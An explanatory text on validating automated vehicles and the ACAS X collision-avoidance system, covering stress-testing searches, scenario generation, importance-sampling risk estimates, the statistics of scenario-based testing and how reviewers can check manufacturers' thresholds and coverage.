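The engineers chose the values in this test by hand, and other values might produce a worse outcome. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Covering the ranges of speeds and gaps in the logical scenario for the cut-in, in steps of 1 km/h and 1 m, would take about 454,000 runs. Adding ten levels of grip and ten sideways speeds would raise the number to about 45 million.

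A search reduces the work by learning from each run:

1. The tester defines the parameters and their ranges.
2. The simulator runs a first batch, often with random values.
3. A criticality measure scores each run.
4. The algorithm picks new values, mostly close to those of the worst runs but sometimes far away, in case there is a different problem elsewhere.
5. The simulator runs these, and the cycle repeats until the computing budget runs out.

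*Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that ranks near misses as well as collisions. The score is minus the smallest distance between the vehicles if they miss, and half their relative speed at impact if they collide. A miss by 3 m scores −3, a miss by 1 m scores −1, and a collision at a relative speed of 8 m/s scores +4.

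### Search for the most likely failure in ACAS X

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to a failure, whereas a search for the worst outcome tends to find freak events. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the FAA was still developing. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision.

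The method uses reinforcement learning to find the choices that earn the highest reward:

1. The simulator sets up two aircraft that are likely to come into conflict, based on a model of American radar data.
2. In each simulated second, the algorithm chooses a disturbance, which here is how the pilots turn, climb or change speed when they are not following an instruction from ACAS X.
3. The traffic model gives the likelihood p of that choice, and the algorithm receives log p as its reward. Unlikely behaviour therefore costs it more.
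4. If the flight ends in a near mid-air collision, the algorithm receives a large bonus. If not, it loses points equal to the closest distance between the aircraft.
5. The algorithm starts again from the same positions. It favours choices that have led to high totals but keeps trying new ones. In the two-aircraft tests, it did this 2,000 times per encounter.

Adding the logarithms of the likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so the path with the highest total is the most likely failure found. Suppose one path to a collision consists of five manoeuvres with a probability of 0.1 each, and another consists of one with a probability of 0.001 and four with a probability of 0.9 each. The first path has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the second about 1 in 1,500. The algorithm would rank the second path higher, even though it contains the least likely manoeuvre.

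ACAS X came as a finished program with no access to its internal state, so the algorithm couldn't save a flight halfway through and continue from there. Lee and colleagues instead had the algorithm choose the starting numbers for the simulator's random number generator. The same numbers always produce the same flight, so the algorithm can return to any point by replaying them, and developers can replay each failure.

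The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, and in 25 of 100 with three. These are not failure rates, because the starting positions and the search were both chosen to make such collisions more likely. In a separate comparison, ordinary random simulation found no near mid-air collisions when given the same computing time as the search.

Most of the failures had several causes. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds one pilot took to respond to an instruction to climb. That pilot then started climbing from below the other aircraft while both were turning towards each other. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting messages from the others' systems and followed the same climb rate, so they kept getting closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were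 working on it.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor TCAS side by side. For each system, they searched 2,700 starting positions for cases where only that system failed, and kept the ten best paths from each position. Only ACAS X failed in 28 of these paths, which came from 10 starting positions, and only TCAS failed in 39, which came from 22. Counting starting positions gives the better comparison because paths from the same position may be nearly identical. This count favours ACAS X more clearly, which is consistent with its lower average risk in large simulations.

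The likelihoods are only as accurate as the traffic model. The simulated pilots did not get the warning about nearby traffic that real pilots get before the first instruction, so Lee and colleagues think sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft are even rarer than their model predicts. The simulated sensors also had no noise, and the pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search could not find failures that begin with a bad measurement or a pilot who ignores an instruction.

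### Combinatorial, evolutionary and generative methods

Combinatorial testing suits factors that are either present or absent. The 16 factors in the fatal crash have 65,536 possible combinations, but eight well-chosen tests can cover every pair of factors in all four states (both present, neither, or only one of the two). These tests find faults that need two conditions. They would probably miss a combination of four, such as an iced road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian on the carriageway.

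The method can also generate road layouts. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that the ten built-in maps of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, contain only two roundabouts, so a car driving random routes rarely reaches one.

Evolutionary methods suit numerical parameters such as speeds and gaps. They keep the most critical scenarios of each generation, mix their values, change some values at random and test the resulting scenarios. Javanmardi and colleagues varied when two cars entered a junction and how fast one of them drove, using 500 scenarios per generation for 60 generations.

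The algorithm can keep its results diverse by searching for different parameter values or for different collision angles. In an example run, searching for different parameter values produced six scenarios but only two types of collision, while searching for different angles produced four scenarios, all distinct. Searching by angle also found rear-end collisions, which the other method had missed.

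Part of the explanation is probably that both cars kept a constant speed. If both enter the junction two seconds later, two of the three parameters change but the collision is the same. The constant speed also means that the search did not test an automated driving system, since the car under test never reacted. The search used about 30,000 runs, which would have been enough for a grid of 31 values per parameter. Evolutionary search becomes more useful when there are too many parameters for a grid.

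Generative models learn from earlier tests which disturbances cause trouble. In *Revealing Safety-Critical Scenarios for UTM via Transformer*, Tang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a system that manages drone traffic from a central computer. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on about 17 billion tokens of stress-test data. The model proposes a disturbance for a particular drone, such as an obstacle or a weak network connection, and a filter removes physically impossible proposals.

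In 700 hours of simulation in two regions that the training data did not cover, a model with 2 billion parameters found vulnerabilities more than eight times as efficiently as expert-guided testing. A model with 1.2 billion parameters was about three times as efficient. The larger model chose hazardous disturbances at about 2% of the moments when it could act, which was no more often than the experts did. It was more efficient because it kept disturbing traffic over many steps, and the traffic system can recover from a single disturbance.

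The factor of eight probably exaggerates the advantage over experts starting from scratch, because the developers had already used the expert method to find and fix bugs, leaving few for it to find. The result still shows that the model can find new problems after the expert method has stopped being productive. However, in one region nearly 80% of the larger model's disturbances belonged to just two of the four types, so a tester should check the other two separately.

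Language models can also write scenarios from a description. In *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn that such a scenario may read well but contain movements no vehicle could make. They reviewed 31 studies of scenario generation and found no standard measures for comparing the methods, so an eightfold improvement in one study can't be compared with a result from another.

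### When a search produces unavoidable crashes

An algorithm that searches the cut-in for the highest required deceleration will end up at the limits of the permitted ranges, with the automated car driving at 130 km/h and another car merging 5 m ahead at 40 km/h. Avoiding that collision by braking would require a deceleration of 62.5 m/s², about ten times what a car can deliver. The search has found what the tester asked for, but this case can't be used to judge the quality of the automated car.

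The problem gets worse when the algorithm also controls how the other cars drive. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AuthSim*, describe simulated cars that ram the automated car from the side or change lanes right in front of it. Li and colleagues collected figures from earlier analyses of simulated crashes:

| Source of the scenarios | Crashes | Caused by other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts, other cars at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
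| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| CARLA Leaderboard with random starts | 104 | 25 (24%)* |

*Crashes that the analysts could not attribute to the automated car.

A crash that another driver causes may still be preventable. If a driver runs a red light 80 m ahead, the automated car should stop. Zhang and colleagues argue that an automated car must tolerate some misbehaviour by others, and they count failure to do so as a weakness of the car. Testers should therefore discard only the crashes that the car could not have avoided, rather than every crash that was someone else's fault.

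Likelihood terms, such as those in adaptive stress testing, remove behaviour that rarely occurs. They don't guarantee that the car can avoid a collision, since even a common manoeuvre such as a late merge may make one unavoidable.

Realism constraints limit what the other vehicles may do. Yang and colleagues divide the space ahead of the automated car into three regions. In the danger region, the car cannot avoid a collision even if it brakes fully and immediately. In the boundary region, it can avoid one, but only by starting to brake fully before an assumed reaction time is over. In the safety region, it can take the whole reaction time, brake less hard and still avoid a collision. A reinforcement-learning algorithm controls the other vehicle and gets more reward when that vehicle enters the boundary region.

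For the cut-in, the danger region ends at 10.3 m with braking of 6 m/s². The boundary region extends to 18 m, assuming a reaction time of 0.5 seconds during which the car may still accelerate at 2 m/s². It therefore includes a merge at 12 m, where a car with the EU's assumed delays cannot avoid a collision by braking. The regions make impossible tests less common but don't rule them out. Compared with existing methods, the average cut-in distance rose by 5.25%, equivalent to merging at 21 m instead of 20 m, and the average time interval before a collision rose by 27.12%.

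The strictest remedy is to show that a safe response exists before using the test. A tester can give the same scenario to a reference driving program or have a solver search for a safe path. The test is passable if either succeeds, but it may still be passable if both fail, because the car being tested may drive better than the reference program. Li and colleagues therefore prefer a mathematical proof, but offer one only for simple conflicts with one other vehicle.

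### Choose the hardest test that a car can still pass

Li and colleagues argue that the best test is the most critical one that still has a safe response. They call one test more critical than another if every response that is safe in the first is also safe in the second, but not the other way round. When another car cuts in, a smaller gap leaves fewer safe responses. Under the EU's braking assumptions, the automated car can wait 7.8 seconds before braking fully if the other car merges 100 m ahead, but only 0.6 seconds if it merges 20 m ahead. At 13.1 m it has to brake at once, and below that no braking response is safe. The best test is therefore a merge just over 13.1 m ahead.

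A harder test would fail good cars, but a much easier one might let bad cars pass. Li and colleagues show how a test can be too easy, using the example of an automated car that joins a priority road while another vehicle approaches at the same speed. The two can collide only if both are within 5 m of the merge point at the same time. If their distances to that point differ by more than 10 m, the automated car merges safely even if it doesn't detect the other vehicle. Li and colleagues conclude that the car should fail a useful test unless it changes its speed.

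This is a good rule for choosing collision tests, but the easier tests are still needed. They would be unnecessary only if the car were "rational", meaning that if it passes a hard test, it also passes the easier versions. Li and colleagues tested eight open driving programs, and most lacked this property or a related kind of consistency. A car might brake correctly for a merge at 14 m but try to overtake after one at 40 m and hit a car in the next lane. Testers should therefore sample the easier gaps too, and repeat identical tests to see whether the result changes.

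There is also rarely a single hardest test. A merge just over 13.1 m ahead is the limit on a dry road, but with a friction coefficient of 0.4 the limit is about 18.5 m. A car with a wrong grip estimate could pass the first test and fail the second, so the tester needs tests along the whole boundary. Some tests beyond the boundary, where the car can't avoid a collision, are also worthwhile if the tester judges them by how much the car reduces the impact speed.

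### Remove copies of the same failure

An algorithm rewarded for one measure keeps returning to the first weakness it finds. Li and colleagues report that DoppelTest, which puts several copies of the same driving program in the same traffic, generated 330 scenarios. Of these, 52 ended in crashes, but only four of the crashes were distinct. The other 48 repeated them with differences that didn't affect the automated car, such as an extra vehicle that was never in its way.

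The number of crashes is therefore a poor measure of how well a search works. It is also a poor measure of progress, since fixing one fault could make a dozen crashes disappear. Testers should group failures by how they happened and what caused them, then report the number of groups. They can also lower the score of any run that resembles a failure already found, so that the algorithm searches elsewhere. The choice of features for comparing runs matters, as the six scenarios with two collision types show.

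Even a diverse search finds only the problems its measure can detect. A search guided by time to collision would miss tailgating at equal speeds, but one guided by headway would find it. Neither would find a car that stops for no reason on an empty road, so testers also need a score for needless braking and delays.

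## Weight baseline and critical results to estimate risk

The share of critical tests that end in a collision depends on which tests the tester chooses, so it does not measure the risk of using the car. Suppose that 5 out of 500 critical cut-ins end in a collision, a failure rate of 1%. With the same car, the rate may rise to 3% if the tester swaps half of these tests for harder ones, or fall to 0.5% if they add 500 easy ones.

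*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes microscopic risk, the risk in a single scenario, from macroscopic risk, the average risk to society, such as the rate of fatal accidents. To estimate macroscopic risk from microscopic risk, the tester has to know how often each kind of scenario occurs in real traffic.

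### Add up the risk over all scenario classes

The tester divides everything that can happen in the operational design domain (ODD) into classes that don't overlap, then adds up their contributions:

R = E₁p₁S₁ + E₂p₂S₂ + … + EₙpₙSₙ

E is the exposure to a class of scenarios, p is the probability that the car crashes when a scenario in that class occurs, and S is the average harm per crash. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) proposes this calculation for approving vehicles, using exposure data from cars that constantly upload their recordings.

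Suppose that one cut-in in 10,000 is critical and that the car crashes in 1% of critical cut-ins. At 0.2 cut-ins per kilometre, as in the invented motorway recordings, the car meets a critical cut-in every 50,000 km, and one of these leads to a crash every 5 million km. If each crash has a 0.1% chance of killing someone, critical cut-ins cause one fatal crash per 5 billion km. That is about 5% of the German rate of one fatal accident per 226 million km, so the car could face about 20 scenario classes this dangerous before its fatal accident rate exceeded that of human drivers.

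The sum covers only the classes on the list. A class that nobody thought of counts as zero.

### Correct for the choice of tests

Importance sampling is a way to test critical scenarios far more often than they occur and still estimate their contribution correctly. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in real operation, q(x) the probability that the test picks it, and f(x) the probability that the car then crashes. The crash risk per scenario is

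θ = Σ P(x) f(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

θ = Σ q(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over tests picked with probability q, in which each result counts P(x)/q(x) times. This ratio is the importance weight. After n tests, the estimate is therefore

θ ≈ (sum of the weights of all tests that ended in a crash) / n

The estimate is right on average if q(x) is above zero for every scenario that can occur and end in a crash.

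Suppose the tester runs 1,000 cut-ins, half of them critical:

| | Share of real cut-ins | Share of tests | Weight | Crashes in 500 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 5 |
| Routine | 0.9999 | 0.5 | About 2 | 0 |

The five crashes have a combined weight of 0.001. Dividing this by the 1,000 tests gives one crash per million cut-ins. With only five crashes, the relative error is about 1/√5, or 45%, and the 95% confidence interval for the critical cut-ins runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 crashes per million. A tester who sampled cut-ins as they occur in traffic would need about 5 million runs to see five crashes, 5,000 times as many as in the weighted test.

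The weight of 0.0002 is correct only if the 500 critical cut-ins have the same mix of gaps and speeds as critical cut-ins in real traffic. If the tester favours the smallest gaps, each test needs its own weight. A search algorithm that seeks out the worst cases usually has no known q(x), so the crashes it finds can't go into the estimate.

With the ideal q, testers would pick only scenarios that end in a crash, in proportion to how often they occur. Every test would then have the same weight, and a single one would give the exact risk. But choosing this q requires knowing in advance which scenarios end in a crash. In practice, testers guess f(x) from a simpler model of the car, and a bad guess makes the test less efficient.

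### When routine cut-ins also crash

Now suppose the car also crashes in one routine cut-in per million, perhaps because its camera software loses track of a vehicle for no obvious reason. Almost all cut-ins are routine, so this adds about one crash per million cut-ins, and the true risk doubles.

The 500 routine tests have only a 1 in 2,000 chance of including such a crash. The tester will almost certainly report one crash per million, with an error of 45%, and have no sign that half the risk is missing. If a routine test does crash, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 2,000 crashes per million cut-ins, a thousand times too high. The method is still right on average over many repetitions, but a tester who runs it once can't rely on that average.

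The tester should therefore report the two classes separately. For routine cut-ins, 500 tests without a failure give an upper bound of 3/500, or 6,000 crashes per million. These tests provide almost no evidence about whether the risk is as low as one per million.

Choosing a better split between the classes doesn't help much. For a fixed number of tests, the most precise estimate comes from giving each class a number of tests proportional to

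E × √(p(1 − p))

With the crash rates in this example, that means about 100 routine tests for every critical one. Even then, the tester needs about 1.3 million runs for a relative error of 45%, compared with 2.5 million for unweighted sampling, so the speed-up falls from a factor of 5,000 to about 2.

Importance sampling therefore saves a lot of work only when nearly all the risk is in scenarios that the tester can identify in advance. That may not be true of automated cars. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) cites a study in which more than 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand.

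Real driving can fill some of the gap, though mostly after launch. Showing that fewer than one in a million routine cut-ins ends in a crash requires 3 million crash-free cut-ins. If each car drives 200 km a day and encounters 0.2 cut-ins per kilometre, a test fleet of 100 cars needs about two years to reach that number, and a fleet of ten thousand needs about a week.

### Experiments with accelerated testing

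Researchers first used importance sampling for short manoeuvres. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) describes an earlier simulation study of lane changes that was 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic.

Longer drives are harder because a drive's weight is the product of the weights of all its altered manoeuvres. Suppose each altered manoeuvre has a weight of 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability in the test. The average squared weight, which largely determines how many tests are needed, then grows by a factor of 1.25 per manoeuvre. It is about 3 after 5 manoeuvres and about 5 billion after 100.

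Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, solved this by altering very few manoeuvres. They took recordings of motorway driving around Ann Arbor, in daylight and on dry roads, and counted how often drivers in a given situation braked, accelerated or changed lanes. Simulated drivers then behaved with the same frequencies. Every second, the program did the following:

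1. For each vehicle near the automated car, it multiplied the natural probability of each possible manoeuvre by the estimated chance that the manoeuvre would lead to a crash.
2. It picked the vehicle with the highest total.
3. It drew that vehicle's manoeuvre partly from the natural frequencies and partly from a distribution that favoured dangerous manoeuvres, and recorded the weight.
4. It let all other vehicles drive naturally.

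The researchers call the product in the first step "criticality", although it includes exposure. The program altered only about six manoeuvres per mile, or less than 2% of those near the car. Because drawing partly from the natural frequencies gives every natural manoeuvre a probability above zero, it protects the estimate when the guessed crash chances are wrong.

The team tested two simple driving programs over 400 m stretches until the result was precise to within about 30%. One program needed 87,400 tests instead of 43.9 million, a speed-up of about 500. The other needed 23,200 instead of 141 million, a speed-up of about 6,000. These speed-ups are uncertain. When the team repeated the tests with three different mixes of natural and dangerous manoeuvres, the second program needed between 2,270 and 9,400 tests on average, a speed-up of 15,000 to 62,000.

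In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when another vehicle should make a dangerous move, and with what probability. Most moments in traffic contain no danger and would teach the network almost nothing, so the researchers removed them from the training data. They rewarded the network for making the crash estimate more precise, rather than for causing as many crashes as possible.

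On a simulated two-lane motorway, the method needed an average of 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. Across seven combinations of lanes and distances, it was between 940 and 2,300 times faster than testing in natural traffic. The car crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 tests in the adversarial traffic, but in only 1.6 of every 10 million in natural traffic. The results therefore need to be weighted, because using the raw crash rate would overstate the risk by a factor of about 20,000.

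After weighting, the two methods agreed within the precision of the comparison, which was modest because even 234 million tests in natural traffic produced only about 37 crashes. The researchers also found that an obvious way of training the network made it underestimate the crash rate. A tester should therefore check any learned sampling method against plain simulation at least once, ideally on a car that crashes fairly often.

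The team also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving program, in virtual traffic on two test tracks in Michigan. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on the motorway track and 117 on the urban one, while natural traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. This made testing at least 100,000 times faster, but the traffic was still simulated, so the method does not remove errors in the traffic model.

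The later *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adjusts the sampling to the car under test, because a car that handles cut-ins well may handle other situations poorly. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) used a similar adjustment for overtaking.

### A driving program that passes the cut-in test and still crashes

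The Michigan group's latest results show the difference between passing critical tests and being safe. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two kinds of simulation test on a newer version of Autoware.

One test resembles a driving test for humans. It covers 14 skills, and the car fails a skill if it collides in any test case. For cut-ins, the researchers took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and graded the possible combinations of gap and speed by how hard the car has to brake. They left out trivial and impossible cut-ins and sampled the hard ones most densely. Autoware passed all 36 cut-in cases, although it reacted too cautiously in 81% of runs. It failed 8 of the other 13 skills.

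These results don't give a crash rate, and Liu and colleagues don't use them to estimate one. Trivial cut-ins have a test probability of zero, so the test could never reveal that a car crashes in one of every million of them.

The other test does estimate a crash rate. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town in traffic that was occasionally adversarial. After weighting, the estimate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles. One of the faults was hard to find with fixed scenarios. At a small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path to keep clear of a vehicle edging in, and at certain relative positions the replanning triggered an error that left Autoware stuck. The developers have since fixed the error.

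The estimate depends on the simulated traffic and leaves out perception errors, an important source of danger. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact positions of all road users, so no crash could result from a camera missing a vehicle. They also adjusted how often simulated drivers make mistakes until the mix of crash types resembled the real one. This adjustment partly explains why the simulated human crash rate of 2.93 per million miles is so close to the real rate of 3.00, so the match is not an independent check.

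The 2023 experiment on the urban track found a far lower crash rate. Unweighted sampling would have needed 21 million tests, which implies about 1.4 crashes per million tests. If each test was about a mile long, the 2026 estimate is about 2,000 times higher. Both the software and the simulated traffic had changed by then, and the two results don't show which change caused the difference.

### Errors in exposure, simulation and severity

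Each term in the risk sum is a product, so a percentage error in any factor becomes the same percentage error in the term.

**Exposure.** If critical cut-ins make up one in 5,000 instead of one in 10,000, the estimated risk doubles. Suppose the figure of one in 10,000 comes from recordings that contain only 10 critical cut-ins. Chance alone then gives it a relative error of about 32%. Combined with the 45% from the crash tests, the total is

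√(0.32² + 0.45²) = 55%

More crash tests can reduce this only to 32%, and reducing it further requires more recordings. Fitting a distribution to the recordings can make the estimate worse, since the choice between two similar curves changed the estimated exposure to fast approaches more than twentyfold in the earlier example. Exposure also changes with new roads and road works, and an opponent in war may change it deliberately.

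If the simulator gives the car slightly too much grip, the car might crash in 0.5% of critical cut-ins when the real car would crash in 1%. The estimated risk would then be half the true risk, and adding more runs would not correct this. A fault that the simulator can't reproduce contributes nothing to the estimate. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) distinguishes realism in how each crash develops from realism in the mix of crash types. Adjusting the mix, as the Michigan group did, does not guarantee that the drivers in each crash notice the danger and react as people would.

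Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose a test for simulators. The tester estimates a failure rate on the road and in simulation, then checks with 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than a chosen tolerance. In their invented example, the tolerance is 2 percentage points:

| Step | Near misses | Rate | Confidence that the rates agree |
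|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 17 in 500 | 3.4% | |
| Simulator | 45 in 2,000 | 2.25% | 83% |
| Same simulator, more runs | 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 | 2.9% | Just over 95% |

The improved simulator passes, and a further 50,000 runs give a rate of 2.83%, with a confidence interval of 2.69% to 2.98%. That interval applies only to the simulator. The tester still has only 500 road scenarios, so the rate on the real road could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 5%.

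The test is also unreliable for rare events. At a real crash rate of one per million, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain no crash, so a simulator in which cars never crash would pass. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and want testers to combine the comparison with evidence on the simulator's physics and how carefully its developers built it. Comparing near misses can reveal a bad simulator, but it can't show that a simulator models crashes accurately.

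In Joksch's formula, the risk of death rises with the fourth power of the speed change on impact, so overestimating the speed change by 10% overestimates the risk by 46%. The tester should calculate the harm for each simulated crash and then take the weighted average, instead of averaging the speed changes first. For example, two crashes with speed changes of 2 and 10 m/s have an average of 6 m/s, but their average probability of death is almost four times what the formula gives for 6 m/s.

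Severity can also change which class deserves attention. If routine cut-ins lead to crashes with a speed change of 2 m/s and critical ones to crashes with 5.6 m/s, the routine ones double the number of crashes but add less than 2% to the deaths. If the car fails to detect the merging vehicle and hits it at full speed, the routine cut-ins may double the deaths too.

### Does scenario-based testing have a statistical foundation?

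Zhao and colleagues argue that testers can't tell from scenario-based testing, as practised, when to stop, how much risk remains, whether the testing improves safety more than ordinary driving does, or how errors in the simulator affect the result. They compare the choice between scenario-based testing and counting miles to an old debate about software testing. Some software testers divide the possible inputs into groups and try a few from each, much as scenario-based testing does. Others draw inputs at random, in proportion to how often users would enter them, which resembles counting miles.

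Finding many faults does not necessarily make a product much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing hundreds of these may help less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

Their model makes the comparison precise. Suppose a car has one fault, which causes a failure in a share q of real scenarios, and that developers fix it as soon as a test reveals it. After t randomly drawn tests, the expected remaining failure rate is

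q(1 − q)ᵗ

If the tester instead runs tᵢ tests in each class i, and each has a chance dᵢ of revealing the fault, the expected rate is

q(1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ

Which is lower depends on where the fault is. Suppose there are 100 classes and 10,000 tests, and the fault causes a failure in one in 1,000 scenarios of a single class:

| Share of the class in real driving | Random tests in it | Chance of finding the fault | Scenario-based tests in it | Chance of finding the fault |
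|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1% | 100 | 9.5% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 86% | 100 | 9.5% |

Running the same number of tests for each class works better for the rare class but much worse for the common one, where the fault causes 200 times as many failures. (In describing the second case, the paper once says that scenario-based testing leaves the lower failure rate, but its formula implies the opposite.) In the model, every fix is complete and causes no new faults, so the model overstates how well both methods work.

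One reply to the critique is that importance sampling, an existing statistical method, already estimates the remaining risk and its error. Feng and colleagues applied it to whole drives of up to 25 km. Zhao and colleagues accept the method as valid within a class of scenarios, but object that most such studies cover one kind of scenario rather than the whole ODD. Feng and colleagues' work at Michigan goes somewhat further, but its environment varies only the traffic and the road layout, not the weather, so it estimates the remaining risk for only a small part of what a car will meet.

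There are also proposals for when to stop. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides the scenarios into cells and requires at least

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

tests in each, so that the measured success rate is within ε of the true one with probability 1 − δ. For an error of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, this gives 738 tests. But the formula guarantees this for one cell at a time. To be 95% confident about 100 cells at once, the tester needs 1,659 tests in each. For a crash rate of one per million, with an error no larger than the rate itself, even a single cell would take 1.8 trillion tests. The rule is practical for finding weak cells but not for proving a low crash rate.

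Supporters can also answer that scenario tests are mainly for finding faults, and that road driving supplies the statistics. This is a fair defence of the tests, but it concedes that they can't replace the driving. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the methods for reducing road tests and found that each had gaps or other serious weaknesses, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. (Continental, a car parts supplier with an interest in cheaper tests, funded the work.)

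The critique is therefore right about the common practice of reporting how many scenarios a car passed, but it doesn't show that scenario tests are useless as evidence of risk. Zhao and colleagues themselves conclude that neither approach is always better. A tester who records how often each scenario occurs and how likely it was to be selected for the test can at least calculate part of the risk and state which part is missing.

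### Priority scores order the tests but do not estimate risk

Testers who can't run every scenario often rank scenarios by a score. ISO 34505, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025), describes how to evaluate scenarios by frequency, criticality and complexity and how to order the resulting tests. An annex describes how to sort them by several criteria at once.

The final draft from ISO defines complexity by the number of factors that multiply the possible combinations, such as additional road users or rain. As an example of a criticality measure before the test, it suggests a weighted sum of the expected time to collision and the relative speed at impact. The weight on the time must be negative because a longer time is safer. Such a sum may work well for deciding what to test first, but it has no unit that can be converted into crashes per kilometre.

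Suppose a tester rates each property from 0 to 5 and adds them up. The scores here are invented:

| Scenario | Frequency | Criticality | Complexity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge 100 m ahead, dry road | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Merge 12 m ahead, wet road | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Merge 5 m ahead by a reversing lorry | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The reversing lorry ranks above the routine merge even though its frequency is zero. When summing risk, the tester weights each scenario by exposure, so one that never occurs adds nothing to the total. The sum also has no separate term for complexity. If rain and dense traffic make the car crash more often, the crash probability already includes their effect.

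The ranking is still useful early in development, when the aim is to find serious faults quickly. After developers fix those faults, the tester can freeze the software and draw a new set of tests with known probabilities. The crashes from the priority tests should not go into the new estimate, because they came from older software and nobody recorded the probability of selecting each test.

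## Judge whether the finished set of tests is adequate

A reviewer, for example at an approval authority, may receive a catalogue of several thousand scenarios, each marked pass or fail. Even a perfect score means little until the reviewer knows how the manufacturer chose the scenarios and thresholds, and the dates are the first thing to check.

### Ask when the manufacturer set its thresholds

A manufacturer that already knows the results can remove failures by changing a threshold. Suppose the automated car in the motorway cut-in hits a vehicle that merges 14 m ahead. With assumed braking of 6 m/s², the collision counts as preventable and is a failure. With 5 m/s², the 14 m gap falls below the limit for a preventable collision, so the same collision becomes excusable. Both values look reasonable, so a reviewer can't tell from the number alone whether the manufacturer chose it to hide a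 crash.

The reviewer should ask for the dated documents that set the thresholds, the pass criteria and the rule for ending a test, along with their change histories and a log of when each test ran. A late change can be legitimate, for instance if the testers find that the track was more slippery than they had assumed. The manufacturer should then explain the change, report the results under both the old and new thresholds, and run fresh tests under the new one.

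### Move the threshold and count again

Suppose the car crashes in four of 100 cut-ins, at gaps of 13.5, 14, 14.6 and 16 m. The number of preventable collisions depends on the assumptions behind the limit:

| Assumed braking | Assumed reaction time | Limit | Preventable collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 0.1 s | 13.1 m | 4 |
| 5 m/s² | 0.1 s | 15.1 m | 1 |
| 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 17.5 m | 0 |

If a small change reverses the verdict like this, the reviewer should ask for evidence that supports the disputed value, such as braking measured on the actual car. The reviewer can repeat the count without the manufacturer's help if they have the gap and impact speed of every run.

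The boundary between routine and critical scenarios needs the same check, since it lies at 28.5 or 23 m depending on how much braking counts as routine. Suppose a car brakes hard for a merge 25 m ahead and doesn't collide. If the boundary is 28.5 m, the merge is critical and the car passes, because a critical test checks only for a collision. If the boundary is 23 m, the same merge is routine and the car fails, because a routine test also requires smooth braking.

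### Measure how much of the ODD the tests cover

*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Dutch research institute TNO and its partners, covers six kinds of scenario metric. Each suggests a question for the reviewer:

| Metric | What it measures | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether a description contains all the necessary information | Could another laboratory repeat the test? |
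| Criticality | The risk in a scenario | Does the measure suit this type of scenario? |
| Coverage | How much of the operational design domain (ODD) the set includes | Which conditions have few tests or none? |
| Diversity | How much the scenarios differ from each other | How many are near copies? |
| Exposure | How often a scenario occurs | Where do the frequencies come from? |
| Complexity | How challenging a scenario is | Do the hard tests combine several conditions? |

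Whether a description is complete depends on the system. It needs to include the colour of the car ahead only if the system responds differently to different colours.

To calculate coverage, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, label scenarios with tags for relevant conditions. They set a target of n scenarios for each combination of a tag and a category, such as cut-ins with a lorry nearby. If N is the number actually found, then

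coverage = sum of min(n, N) over all combinations / (n × number of combinations)

Scenarios beyond the target don't count, so a surplus of common ones can't make up for a lack of rare ones.

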